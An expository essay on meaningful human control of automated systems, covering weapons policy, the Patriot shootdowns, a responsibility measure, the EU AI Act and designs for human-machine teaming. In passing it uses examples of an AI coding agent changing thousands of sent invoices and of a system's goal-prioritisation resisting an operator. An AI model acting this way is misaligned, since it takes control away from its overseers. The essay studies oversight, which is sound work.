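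## What meaningful human control requires besides information

Suppose the coding agent had clearly shown the developer that its script would change 12,000 invoices. The developer would know enough to object, but might lack the authority to refuse or have only a few seconds before the script ran. If the developer approved the script, someone would have to answer for the result. Since 2013, writers on weapons have discussed such conditions under the name "meaningful human control".

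### Where the phrase comes from

An autonomous weapon, once launched, chooses and attacks targets without further human intervention. Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises new weapons, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" for what such a weapon might lack. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) traces the phrase to the organisation's 2013 paper on British policy. In 2014, meaningful human control was a major theme when states discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations (UN). *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that campaigners cited the difficulty of establishing such control as a reason to ban these weapons.

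Roff and Moyes (2016) start from two premises in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates a target, without understanding what is happening, does not really control the weapon. Horowitz and Scharre illustrate the second premise with a person in a room who presses a button whenever a light comes on, firing a weapon each time without knowing the target.

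Article 36 (2016) treats the word "meaningful" as a placeholder. Using "appropriate" or "effective" instead would still leave the control to be defined. The table takes two accounts of what the control consists of and groups their conditions by what each concerns.

| | Roff and Moyes | Horowitz and Scharre |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The user has accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the place where it will operate. The technology is transparent. | Operators know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the attack is lawful. |
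| Time | A person acts while the information is still current, and someone or something can intervene in time. | No separate condition. |
| Authority | A person makes a legal judgement about each attack. | Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. |
| Training | Not one of their four elements, but part of the preparation before a war. | Operators have proper training. |
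| Accountability | People answer for what they start or fail to stop, and so do the organisations behind them. | The result that the other conditions should secure. |
| The machine | It is predictable and reliable. | Its makers have designed and tested it for effective control. |

Only Roff and Moyes list time as a separate condition, and it affects how useful the information is. Suppose a commander launches a weapon that attacks any vehicle carrying a certain kind of radar. If it searches two square kilometres for ten minutes, a photograph taken just before the launch shows most of what the commander needs to know. If it searches 200 square kilometres for two days, a column of refugees could enter the area on the second morning. The commander may know both areas equally well at launch, but knowledge of the second soon goes out of date. Article 36 therefore argues that, in equally complex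 surroundings, a larger area and a longer search always mean less control.

For the same reason, Article 36 wants human control over each individual attack. The laws of war require people to check the target, weigh the likely harm to civilians and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Article 36 infers that a machine may not go on from one attack to the next without a new human judgement. But the law does not define how long an attack can last or how much ground it can cover. The organisation worries that autonomous weapons will lead people to define "attack" so broadly that one judgement covers a whole campaign.

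In 2014 another campaign group, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, went further and said commanders should have full awareness of the target area and a way to call off any attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that commanders have lacked such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that a stone can't be recalled once it is launched. They think a definition that rules out weapons armies already use without controversy is unlikely to be adopted.

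Their reply is a good argument about what states will accept, but it is weaker on what they should accept. A stone lands within seconds, so much less can change between the decision to throw it and the harm than during the two days a weapon might spend searching. People may therefore reasonably insist on being able to recall the weapon, even if they accept that they cannot recall a stone.

The person must also be free to say no, which neither list states separately. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) describes a "double bind" in which an organisation gives operators a duty without the authority to carry it out. A nurse who must supervise a drug pump but needs a doctor's permission to stop it is in this position, however clear the pump's display is.

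### Tracking and tracing

Lists like these do not explain why the conditions matter or how to judge a system that meets only some of them. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to supply a theory. They start from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's philosophical account of when people are responsible for their actions. On that account, a person controls an action if the process that produces it responds to reasons and is the person's own.

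Suppose a man with a severe fear of open spaces sees someone collapse in the street. He knows he ought to help but cannot make himself leave the house. His own mind keeps him inside, but it does not respond to his strongest reason, so he lacks this kind of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same test to people who act through machines and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

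The first requirement is tracking, which means that a system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. It must behave differently if those reasons or facts are different, so a good record does not establish tracking. One example is an image classifier that correctly told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background, because most of the wolf photographs contained snow. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

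The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. That person must also be able to see that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

A well-informed operator is not enough to meet either condition. Suppose the collision-avoidance system on the ship's bridge prioritizes other craft by the size of their radar echo, which works well among cargo ships. Crossing a bay, the navigator sees two people in a kayak ahead. The display accurately shows that the system has detected the kayak, has given it the lowest priority, and will hold course to keep clear of a barge. The navigator has excellent situation awareness at all three levels but cannot change course, because the owner has locked the manual steering to keep the fleet on schedule.

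The system fails the tracking condition because the danger to two people makes no difference to where the ship goes. Whether it meets the tracing condition depends on the people behind it:

| Person | Understands the system's limits? | Could rightly be held responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator | Yes, from the display | No, because the owner has locked the steering |
| Programmers | Yes, but they believe the navigator can take over | They have no reason to think so, because nobody told them about the lock |
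| Owner | No, because the supplier never mentioned the priority rule | Yes, and the owner accepts this |

No one person meets both parts of the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar military case. The programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon. This creates a responsibility gap, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

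A system can also meet the tracking condition even if no operator knows what is happening at the time. In Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash, the car's safety system braked for the pedestrian even though the driver did nothing. It responds to the reason that matters most, a person in the road, whether or not the driver has seen her. If the engineers who built it understand when it fails and accept responsibility for it, the system also meets the tracing condition. Designers can also change the surroundings. A driverless shuttle that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under control if it runs in a lane that cyclists cannot enter.

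Peter Asaro and some other campaigners hold that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think people can exercise control earlier and at a distance, through design, planning and training, though they doubt that current weapons could meet the tracking condition on a battlefield without supervision. Article 36 would reject even a much better weapon on those terms, because it holds that the law is addressed to human beings and requires them to judge each case. On this view, people who program that judgement into a machine give up a duty, however well the machine performs. Better technology cannot settle this disagreement, because the disagreement is about whether people owe those they attack a fresh decision.

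The two conditions have weaknesses. Someone has to decide whose reasons the system should respond to, and people will disagree about that. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both conditions, so meaningful control does not make an action right. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, and consider it useful that the commander is clearly to blame. The phrase "in a position to understand" is also loose enough that a company could claim to meet it by naming an engineer who had access to the manual.

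Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, however, do not think formal duties are enough. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. It includes the weapon's accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that place, how quickly staff could switch it off, whether the enemy could take it over, and how well its crew are trained. A procedure can require a general to consider all this, but that doesn't make the general able to do it. They propose training and experience to build the understanding needed to use the information a display provides.

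### Information loops and control loops

The kayak's navigator is in an information loop but not in the control loop. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these two senses of being "in the loop". An information loop keeps a person up to date, as when a colleague copies someone into an email, but usually doesn't require the person to do anything. In a control loop, sensors supply information, a person or a computer makes a decision, instructions go out to whatever moves the machine, and the sensors register the result.

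The navigator with the locked steering is only in the information loop, while one with a working wheel and a blank screen would be only in the control loop, able to steer but not sensibly. According to Wilson and colleagues, researchers who describe operators as out of the loop usually mean the information loop. Most of the remedies that follow from that research, such as better displays, therefore help people know more but do not by themselves enable them to change what happens.

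Wilson and colleagues also argue that many systems advertised as having a "human in the loop" have no feedback loop. An official who approves a computer's recommendation to refuse a benefit may never learn whether the refusal was a mistake, so neither the official nor the computer can correct the next decision. They use the term "humanwashing" for offering the phrase as reassurance without showing what the human adds. Organizations may also have a legal motive for involving a person. Some European data-protection rights apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so putting a person's name on a decision may remove those rights.

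The distinction is more useful than the overly broad claim that decision systems have no loops. An appeals process can carry the results of decisions back to those who make them. An AI agent that runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next command is in a control loop much like a robot's, and so is a user who can stop it. The paper also presents no new data on how often companies use the phrase misleadingly. But it helps a buyer or regulator question a supplier about what the person sees, what they can change, and what evidence there is that their presence changes anything.

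### The Patriot shootdowns

Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado bomber returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Patriot is a ground-based system that uses radar to track aircraft and missiles, classifies them and can engage them. Its operators had a way to get information and a way to control the system, but the official British findings on the Tornado show that having both achieved little.

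*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, reports that the operators were watching for Iraqi missiles when the Tornado began to descend. Its flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and a symbol on their screen showed one coming straight at them. The battery sent a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not reply. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the aircraft's identification equipment had probably lost power, although it seemed to the crew to be working normally.

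The operators had 60 seconds to decide whether to fire or wait, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). The inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited, because its flight path was changing as it descended. But if the symbol had been right, waiting could have killed them.

The crew's choice follows fairly directly from how others had prepared them. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Ivor Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the battery was following its rules of engagement for self-defence when it misidentified the aircraft. The inquiry judged that those rules were not robust enough to protect friendly aircraft.

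The inquiry also criticised the computer's criteria, in a passage that military pilots reproduced in the forum thread *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*. The criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. In the terms of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the reason that mattered to the system's commanders was whether the object was an enemy missile. The system responded instead to a steep, fast descent, which usually goes together with an enemy missile, as snow did with wolves.

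Better information could still have prevented the shootdown. FlightGlobal describes the battery as working in "autonomous mode", which here means that it lacked its normal links to headquarters, not that the computer fired on its own. With those links, the operators might have learned that a friendly aircraft was due. But narrower criteria or stricter rules for firing could also have saved the Tornado without adding anything to the display.

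Errors were likely because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the campaign, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. If the system had mistaken one friendly flight in 5,000 for a missile, it would have given about eight false missile warnings alongside the nine real ones. The board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation was designed for heavy missile attacks and suited this war badly. It wanted operators to have more control, which it said would require changes to the software, displays and training.

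Horowitz and Scharre cite the two shootdowns as a real example of an accountability gap, in which a machine engages the wrong target and nobody seems responsible. The Tornado inquiry suggests a slightly different problem, in which responsibility existed but was spread over many decisions made before the operators sat down. Identifiable people chose the criteria, approved the rules and sent the battery into action without its communications equipment. The operators made the last decision, and they did roughly what their training and rules required.

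### How much does the operator change?

Douer and Meyer propose a way to measure how much of a system's outcome comes from the person. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a toss whose result is certain has an entropy of 0. If Z is the final action and Y is everything the machine sensed, calculated and recommended, then

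responsibility = H(Z given Y) / H(Z).

H(Z) is the total uncertainty about the action, and H(Z given Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the machine's output is known. The score is 0 if the output fully determines the action and 1 if it provides no information about the action.

Suppose a weapon system labels half of all objects as targets and half as harmless, and an operator has the final say. The operator departs from the machine 5% of the time, equally often for each label, so the final decisions are also evenly split and H(Z) is 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty is

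−0.05 × log₂(0.05) − 0.95 × log₂(0.95) ≈ 0.29,

which makes the score about 0.29. The next table gives the score for other rates.

| How often the operator departs from the machine | Responsibility score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 |
| 100% | 0 |

The last row follows from the definition because an operator who always does the opposite of what the machine recommends is as predictable as one who always obeys.

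By this measure, a person can have full authority over every decision and still contribute very little to the results. Douer and Meyer conclude that policies that merely require a human in the loop are misleading. Their model treats an operator who must authorise each attack the same as one who only has to stay silent to let it proceed, if both make the same choices. Experiments on approval by habit suggest that people in these two roles would often choose differently.

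The score does not distinguish informed overrides from arbitrary ones. Suppose the machine is right 95% of the time. One operator recognises and overrides exactly the 5% of decisions that are wrong, so every final decision is correct. Another overrides a random 5%, which lowers the share of correct decisions to 90.5%. Both score 0.29. The model assumes that nothing inside the system adds random noise, so it attributes all the remaining uncertainty to the human. In their weapons example, Douer and Meyer also assume a rational operator who knows how good the machine is, which excludes arbitrary overrides.

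The score can also understate the importance of an operator who seldom intervenes, because it measures how often people change the outcome, not how much each change matters. If a machine makes one disastrous recommendation in 1,000 and the operator stops it every time, the operator scores about 0.01 but may have prevented all the serious harm. And because the score is an average over many cases, it cannot be used to determine who was responsible for a particular shootdown.

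Douer and Meyer later tested the model in two laboratory experiments, published in 2021 as *Theoretical, Measured, and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*. Participants classified items with the help of systems of different quality. The model's predictions correlated strongly with how much participants actually influenced the outcomes and with how responsible they felt. The exception was participants who were poor at the task and had a much better system to help them. They relied on the system too little, so they took on more responsibility than was optimal under the model, and this higher responsibility went with worse decisions.

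The score is therefore most useful for finding human roles that are only nominal. If the score is near 0, the organisation should ask what purpose the person serves. Interpreting a higher score requires a second measurement, such as how many of the machine's errors the person catches and how much of its good advice they reject.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers many of these conditions for systems it calls high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop it safely. For systems that identify people remotely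 from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Several of these requirements concern information, while those on reversing and stopping concern control. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article specifies how much time an overseer must have for each decision. Wilson and colleagues consider the legal meaning of effective oversight still unclear, and it may depend on technical standards and court decisions.

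An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, giving organisations longer to prepare, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

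The Act does not cover AI made or used solely for military purposes, so it does not apply to a system like Patriot. States have instead discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) describes the work of the treaty's expert group, which has met formally since 2017 and adopted a set of guiding principles by consensus in 2019.

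Under one of these principles, people must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, observe that the agreement stops there, because states and experts still dispute what control must consist of. According to Puscas, the group has increasingly discussed three practical limits on these weapons: restricting what they may attack, restricting where and for how long they operate, and ensuring that people can supervise them and step in. Only the third depends mainly on what an operator sees during the attack.

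In 2023 the treaty's members told the group to draft elements of a possible agreement by consensus and to report to their review conference in 2026. By early October 2026, with the conference due in November, the talks had produced no binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Because any state can block consensus, what the states agree on may remain close to the general principles of 2019.

### Blame without control

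In a 2022 article on 41 human oversight policies, Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued that the policies rest on an untested assumption that people can supervise algorithms effectively. If people can't, he doubts that the policies protect anyone. Wilson and colleagues quote him as saying that the policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and to avoid accountability for the harm. An agency can point to the human reviewer, who then takes the blame.

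Suppose a welfare office buys software that flags suspicious claims, and a rule says that an official must make every final decision. The official has a seven-hour day and 200 flagged claims, which leaves about two minutes for each, but reading a file properly takes twenty. The official can see the whole file on screen, has formal authority to overrule the software, and signs every decision, but lacks the time to use that information or authority. If the software wrongly flags a disabled claimant, the record will still show that a person reviewed the case.

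Douer and Meyer use the term "moral crumple zone" for people in this position. The operator takes the moral and legal blame when the system fails, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the passengers. A rule of this kind can be worse than none, because the promise of human review makes it easier for the office to buy software it would otherwise have to defend on its merits.

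A defender of meaningful human control can accept all of this and say that the welfare office has not provided such control. Roff and Moyes require timely judgement, and want accountability to reach the organisations that build and run a system as well as the person who starts it. Horowitz and Scharre hold that people who rely on others' decisions are responsible only for their own decisions. On that view, the managers who set the welfare office's workload would answer for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want designers to find out whether people are able and motivated to do what the system requires of them before relying on them.

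This answers the objection to the concept but only part of the objection to the rules. Green's claim is about what agencies do when the law requires them to put a person in charge. Naming an official costs an agency much less than giving that official ten times as long per case, so a stricter definition changes little unless someone checks whether the agency meets it.

The evidence does not support giving up on human review altogether. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better judges than the AI. An official who knows the claimants and has enough time may well catch errors the software makes. Green's own proposal allows for human review. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before they start.

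The welfare office could produce such evidence fairly cheaply by planting wrongly flagged claims among an ordinary day's claims, as Anthropic planted dangerous commands, and then repeating the test with fewer claims per official, so that each claim got more time. If accuracy rose sharply, the office would know how much staff time real oversight requires. If it hardly rose, the officials would need different training, independent information or a different job.

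## Designing how people and machines work together

The welfare office could also set its software to stop sending new files to an official who has fallen behind, and to keep those claimants' payments running until someone has read their cases. This would give the official time to use the information they can already see, though it would add nothing new about any claim. Some human factors researchers think operators need machines that adjust in this way as well as machines that send better messages.

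### Why better messages may not be enough

Erin Chiou and Jessica Lee of Arizona State University make this case in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*. (Jessica Lee is not the Lee of Lee and See.) Their argument has four premises:

1. Research on supervisory control treats the operator as an information processor with limited capacity. It tries to improve performance by changing working conditions, such as workload, or the amount, quality and timing of the machine's messages.
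2. In complex work, people and machines continue to know different things, and much remains uncertain, however good the messages are.
3. Some decisions stay difficult even with all the available information, because they need human judgement.
4. Too much information can tire people, who may then hand over work to the machine and feel less responsible for it.

Chiou and Lee conclude that keeping meaningful human control is a broader problem than communicating information as well as possible. They accept that operators need the right information at the right time, and that more transparency may be the best improvement available in some workplaces.

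Their description of earlier research fits studies of trust fairly well. The 2025 review *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* gives calibration as the purpose of studying trust, and lists monitoring, operator training and interface design as the main ways to achieve it. The description fits research on situation awareness (SA) less well, because some of that research proposes changing the work itself. Endsley and Kaber varied how much of the task people kept, and Bainbridge wanted operators to run the process by hand for part of each shift.

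Some gaps in knowledge between people and machines are hard to close, because a machine can share only the information it has. No summary from the coding agent could have mentioned the rule against altering sent invoices, because the developer had never told it the rule. Other gaps, such as those caused by the Patriot battery's missing links to headquarters, are easier to close. So designers can't cite the complexity of the work as a reason to withhold information that someone already has.

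People also need to use judgement when the information is good. Two navigators can agree on how likely an alarm is to be true, yet disagree about whether to turn, because they differ on how much worse a collision is than a needless turn. Neither a display nor a machine that adapts to them can settle this, so they need time to think and the authority to decide.

The claim that too much information leads people to give up responsibility has less support. Chiou and Lee cite Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, which holds that people make decisions with limited knowledge and mental capacity. This helps explain why too many messages tire people, but not what they do next. Workload ratings in Wright's first convoy experiment also provided little evidence that overload caused people to accept wrong suggestions.

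The argument holds without this premise, since unequal knowledge and the need for judgement already show that control takes more than information. This modest conclusion leaves open whether changing the machine's behaviour would work any better.

### A machine that responds

Chiou and Lee propose a relational view, in which the person and machine together are the smallest unit worth studying. Testing each separately can miss failures that arise between them. Suppose a navigator sees a warning and waits ten seconds for the software to turn the ship, because it usually does. Meanwhile, the software holds course for ten seconds to let the navigator decide. Each follows a sensible rule, but together they lose ten seconds. Uber made a similar mistake by delaying braking for one second without alerting the operator when the delay began.

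Chiou and Lee use the concept of responsivity to turn this view into something engineers can measure. Responsivity is a machine's ability to anticipate a person's needs and goals and respond usefully to them in varied situations. The table applies their five working criteria for responsivity to a cargo ship approaching a harbour in heavy rain while its navigator talks to the port by radio.

| Criterion | What the machine should do | A system that only reports | A system that also responds |
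|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Have the information, time and equipment it needs, and give timely warning when it lacks them | Shows that rain has cut the radar's range to 2 miles | Shows the same message and slows the ship, so that there is still time to avoid anything that appears at 2 miles |
| Human-centredness | Anticipate the person's needs and notice what they have missed | Adds a fishing boat to the screen | Detects that the navigator has not looked at the screen since the boat appeared, and sounds an alert |
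| Collaboration | Make the division of work clear and take the initiative when appropriate | Shows that automatic steering is on | Offers to keep steering until the radio call ends, and hands back control only when the navigator confirms |
| Contextualisation | Interpret changes in its surroundings and its own abilities | Shows that the boat is moving slowly | Infers that the boat may be towing a net, and leaves more room behind it |
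| Prioritisation | Put shared goals ahead of one person's goals | Obeys the navigator's order for full speed and shows the new arrival time | Points out that full speed breaks the captain's rule for poor visibility, and refers the order to the captain |

The reporting system shows only accurate information, but a navigator who is busy on the radio has to make all the adjustments. Slowing down is probably the most useful response in the table, because it gives the navigator more time to act on the other information. Careful engineers already build in some such responses. Under UN Regulation No. 157, for example, a car stops by itself if the driver ignores its request to take over. Responsivity is partly a new name for these precautions, though a list of criteria can help a designer find missing ones.

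Each response is also an action that someone has to supervise. If the ship slows without warning, the vessel behind may come too close. A navigator who expects the ship to keep its speed may also misjudge when it will cross a shipping lane.

Prioritisation could even weaken the operator's control. Chiou and Lee argue that shared goals, such as a commander's, should come first when they conflict with the goals of the person working with the machine. In the kayak case, the fleet's owner could call the schedule a shared goal, and the system would then meet this criterion by resisting a navigator who was trying to save two people. Chiou and Lee think that tracking and tracing do not fully address moment-to-moment problems. But tracking requires a system to respond to the moral reasons that matter, so it rules out this use of prioritisation.

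### How far researchers have tested the criteria

Chiou and Lee's team listed 15 known problems that arise when people work with machines and sorted them into the five criteria. They then ran 16 database searches, which returned 2,981 titles, and selected for full review the 315 that seemed most relevant. At the time of writing, they had found substantial support for each criterion and no sign of a missing one. But support was much easier to find for some items, such as feedback and learned preferences, than for others. Searching for evidence about items the team had already chosen is also a weak way to discover what they had overlooked.

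A later version of the list, in slides by Lee, Chiou and colleagues (2025), *Validating a Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument for AI-Embedded Systems*, has six criteria and 23 items. Most of the original criteria remain, some under new names, and communication has been added, so a project meant to look beyond information now includes a separate criterion for it.

The slides also describe a rating tool called MATRIX. For each behaviour, a person states how beneficial it would be for the task and how often the machine shows it, and the tool combines the two answers. A critical behaviour that the machine shows often is rated "good", and a useful one that it rarely shows is rated "low". A behaviour that is irrelevant to the task and never occurs is rated "excellent", because the person is not missing anything they need.

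Some of these questions are hard for an operator to answer, such as whether the machine detects when the person has missed relevant information. People cannot report what they never noticed, which is also a problem with self-ratings of SA. Researchers would do better to plant signals in a simulation and count how often the machine detects one that the operator missed.

In a survey, machines received significantly higher responsivity scores for tasks that suited them than for tasks that did not. A useful measure has to show this difference, but a simple rating of competence would probably show it too. Researchers still need to show that responsivity scores predict something that measures of reliability do not.

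Lee and colleagues have designed an experiment in which 110 members of the public use a language model to help them search hundreds of news documents for a terrorist threat. Some use a version of the model meant to be highly responsive, and others use a less responsive one. The researchers want to know how responsivity relates to performance and trust, but the slides give only pilot results. People rated the responsive version higher and agreed more closely about it, so they seem to notice the intended difference. There were also signs of copied and pasted responses. If participants were pasting the model's answers into their reports, a more responsive model may not have made them think harder.

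An older set of experiments gives better evidence that a machine's behavior changes what people do. In *Human-Agent Cooperation to Support Resilience*, Chiou (2016) had people run a simulated hospital while a software agent ran another, and the two could share staff. When one side had to request staff and the other had to agree, people provided more staff to a highly cooperative agent than to a less cooperative one. When either side could simply give staff, people gave more timely help to the cooperative agent. Letting both sides give staff freely also moved more staff between the hospitals and led to higher joint scores than requiring requests did. The design of the exchange affected the outcome, as the relational view predicts. But lending staff is very different from catching a machine's errors, and a person who helps a machine more readily may also check it less.

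### Coactive design

Chiou and Lee describe what a good machine does but give engineers no procedure for building one. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues offer a procedure for robots in *Coactive Design* (2014). They object to assigning each task in a job to either a person or a machine, because the tasks still have to fit together. Adaptive automation, which changes the assignments during the job, adds the problem of deciding what to change and when.

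Johnson and colleagues' method starts from interdependence, the ways in which people and machines rely on each other in a shared activity. A dependence is hard if the job cannot be done without help, as when a robot has to move something too heavy for it. It is soft if help is optional but makes the work faster or more reliable, as when someone mentions that it has started to rain. They believe that handling soft dependences well often separates great teams from good ones.

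Relying on help can create new dependencies. A blind person who relies on a guide dog needs a way to tell it where to go. Similarly, a navigator who lets software steer needs a way to redirect it, which someone steering by hand does not need.

For each part of a job, engineers list who can do it, how reliably, and who could help. They then work out what the design has to provide so that this help is possible. The results for a ship might look like this:

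| Part of the job | Who does it | Who can help | What the design has to provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting unlit boats in rain | The radar software, unreliably | The lookout | The lookout can see which echoes the software is unsure of, and can add a boat it has missed. |
| Choosing a turn | The navigator, slowly | The software | The navigator can see the proposed turn and what the ship will do after it. |
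| Making the turn | The software | The navigator | The navigator can stop or change the turn at any point. |

Johnson and colleagues group such requirements under three headings. Observability means each party can see what it needs to know about the other's status and the task. Predictability means each can rely on what the other will do next. Directability means each can influence the other through orders, suggestions or warnings. They also point out that too much information can be as big a problem as too little, so designers should aim for enough of each quality rather than as much as possible.

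The three headings are useful for diagnosis. The kayak's navigator could see the system's priorities and predict its course exactly, but could not direct it, so a better display would not have helped. The officers on the *Royal Majesty* could have changed course at any moment, but they did not observe that the GPS had lost its signal.

Information also travels in both directions in this method. Most displays show the operator what the machine is doing, but the lookout in the table needs a way to report a boat to the software. Otherwise, the software will keep planning turns as if the boat were not there, even though a person on the bridge knows about it.

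As evidence, Johnson and colleagues cite their work in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, in which 26 teams from eight countries attempted three simulated tasks. The competition usefully tested whole systems under the same conditions. But the teams differed in skill, software and effort as well as in design method, so the results can't show how much coactive design contributed.

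### Drone crews with a synthetic pilot

Interactive team cognition, a theory from Nancy Cooke and others, holds that a team's thinking consists of how its members communicate and coordinate, and that this predicts the team's success better than what each member knows. Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016) tested the theory with simulated drone crews in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*.

Each crew has a navigator who plans the route, a pilot who flies the drone, and a photographer who runs the camera. To photograph a target, the navigator sends information about it, the pilot and photographer agree on a height and speed, and the photographer reports whether the picture is good. If I, N and F are the times of the information, the negotiation and the feedback, the coordination score is

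κ = (F − I) / (F − N).

Suppose the information arrives at 10:00, the negotiation takes place at 10:03, and the feedback comes at 10:05. The score is then 5/2, or 2.5. If the information arrives at 10:04 instead, the score is 1/2. A score below 1 means the information came too late for the negotiation. The formula uses only the times of messages, so it can detect poor coordination without anyone asking the crew what they know.

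One experiment examined how people treat a teammate they believe to be a machine. Twenty crews flew five missions, all with human pilots, but in half of the crews the other two members were told that the pilot was software. Members of these crews made 696 suggestions to one another, compared with 511 in the others. Cooke and colleagues interpret this as a wish to control the automation, but the difference was not statistically significant. By contrast, preliminary observations in Cooke and Myers (2013), *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate*, had found that people ignored the supposed software and wrote to it tersely.

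In a later experiment, the synthetic pilot was a real program that imitated human thinking with about 2,400 rules and could exchange written messages. Ten crews flew with it, ten with an inexperienced human pilot, and ten with an experimenter who knew how to keep information moving. The average scores cover five missions of up to 40 minutes each.

| Pilot | Average team score | Change over the missions | Efficiency in handling targets |
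|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic pilot | 293 | Fell | Lowest |
| Inexperienced person | 249 | No significant change | Middle |
| Experimenter | 398 | Rose | Highest |

The crews with the synthetic pilot did about as well overall as those with a novice (the difference between 293 and 249 was not significant). McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* that software could one day be a full member of such a crew, but first has to get better at working with the others.

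When the program flew with simple software partners in 120 test runs, its average individual score was 889, above the human average of 767. With human partners, its individual score was lower than the novices'. A test without human partners would have overestimated how well it would fly in a real crew.

Crews with the synthetic pilot asked for information more often than they volunteered it. In the earlier experiment, crews volunteered more status reports and asked fewer questions as they gained experience, though the drop in questions (from 12.5 to 8.3 per mission) was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. *Team Coordination of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2019) describes good communication in this task as anticipating what others need and sending it before they ask. Entin and Serfaty's naval teams had improved after learning to do the same.

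The experiment does not prove that offering works better than asking. The experimenter also asked scripted questions, so asking at the right time was part of what the best crews did. The experimenter's greater experience as a pilot may also explain some of the difference in scores.

The synthetic pilot also could not understand the full range of ordinary language, so the humans did most of the adapting, following a template when they wrote to it. It stopped interacting in four missions, and the researchers had to estimate the scores for those missions. Current language models would handle the messages far better, but they would still need to judge when a busy teammate needs to hear something.

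These results support the relational view less clearly than they seem to, because offering information is a way of transferring it. The 2019 paper defines team SA as getting the right information from the right person in the right amount of time, which is close to what information-based design has always aimed for. Unlike Endsley's definition, which the National Academies committee uses, this one concerns the exchange of information rather than what each member ends up knowing. The experiments therefore suggest that designers should improve how information moves around a team, including when a machine provides it without being asked.

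### The case for shared control

In *Human control of AI systems*, Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) apply similar reasoning to foundation models, the large, general-purpose models behind today's AI agents. They argue that these systems are poorly suited to human supervision. The models process more data than a person can follow, often fail to detect their own limits, and can respond differently to the same request, so operators have trouble knowing what counts as abnormal behaviour. Systems that do so many things are also hard to summarise on a display. As the system takes over more of the work, its operators may also feel less responsible for the results.

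They call the supervisor's usual role negative control, because the person steps in only to correct something. They prefer positive control, in which the person helps shape what the system does throughout the task. In their view, people and machines produce control together, and this joint control has four requirements.

A person and a machine working together need a shared understanding of the task, their roles and each other's limits. In the invoice case, the developer and the agent would have agreed before starting that nobody may alter an invoice after sending it. They also need to tell each other about changes, such as the failed test. The agent should commit to a course of action when predictability matters, and the pair should develop conventions as they work together repeatedly.

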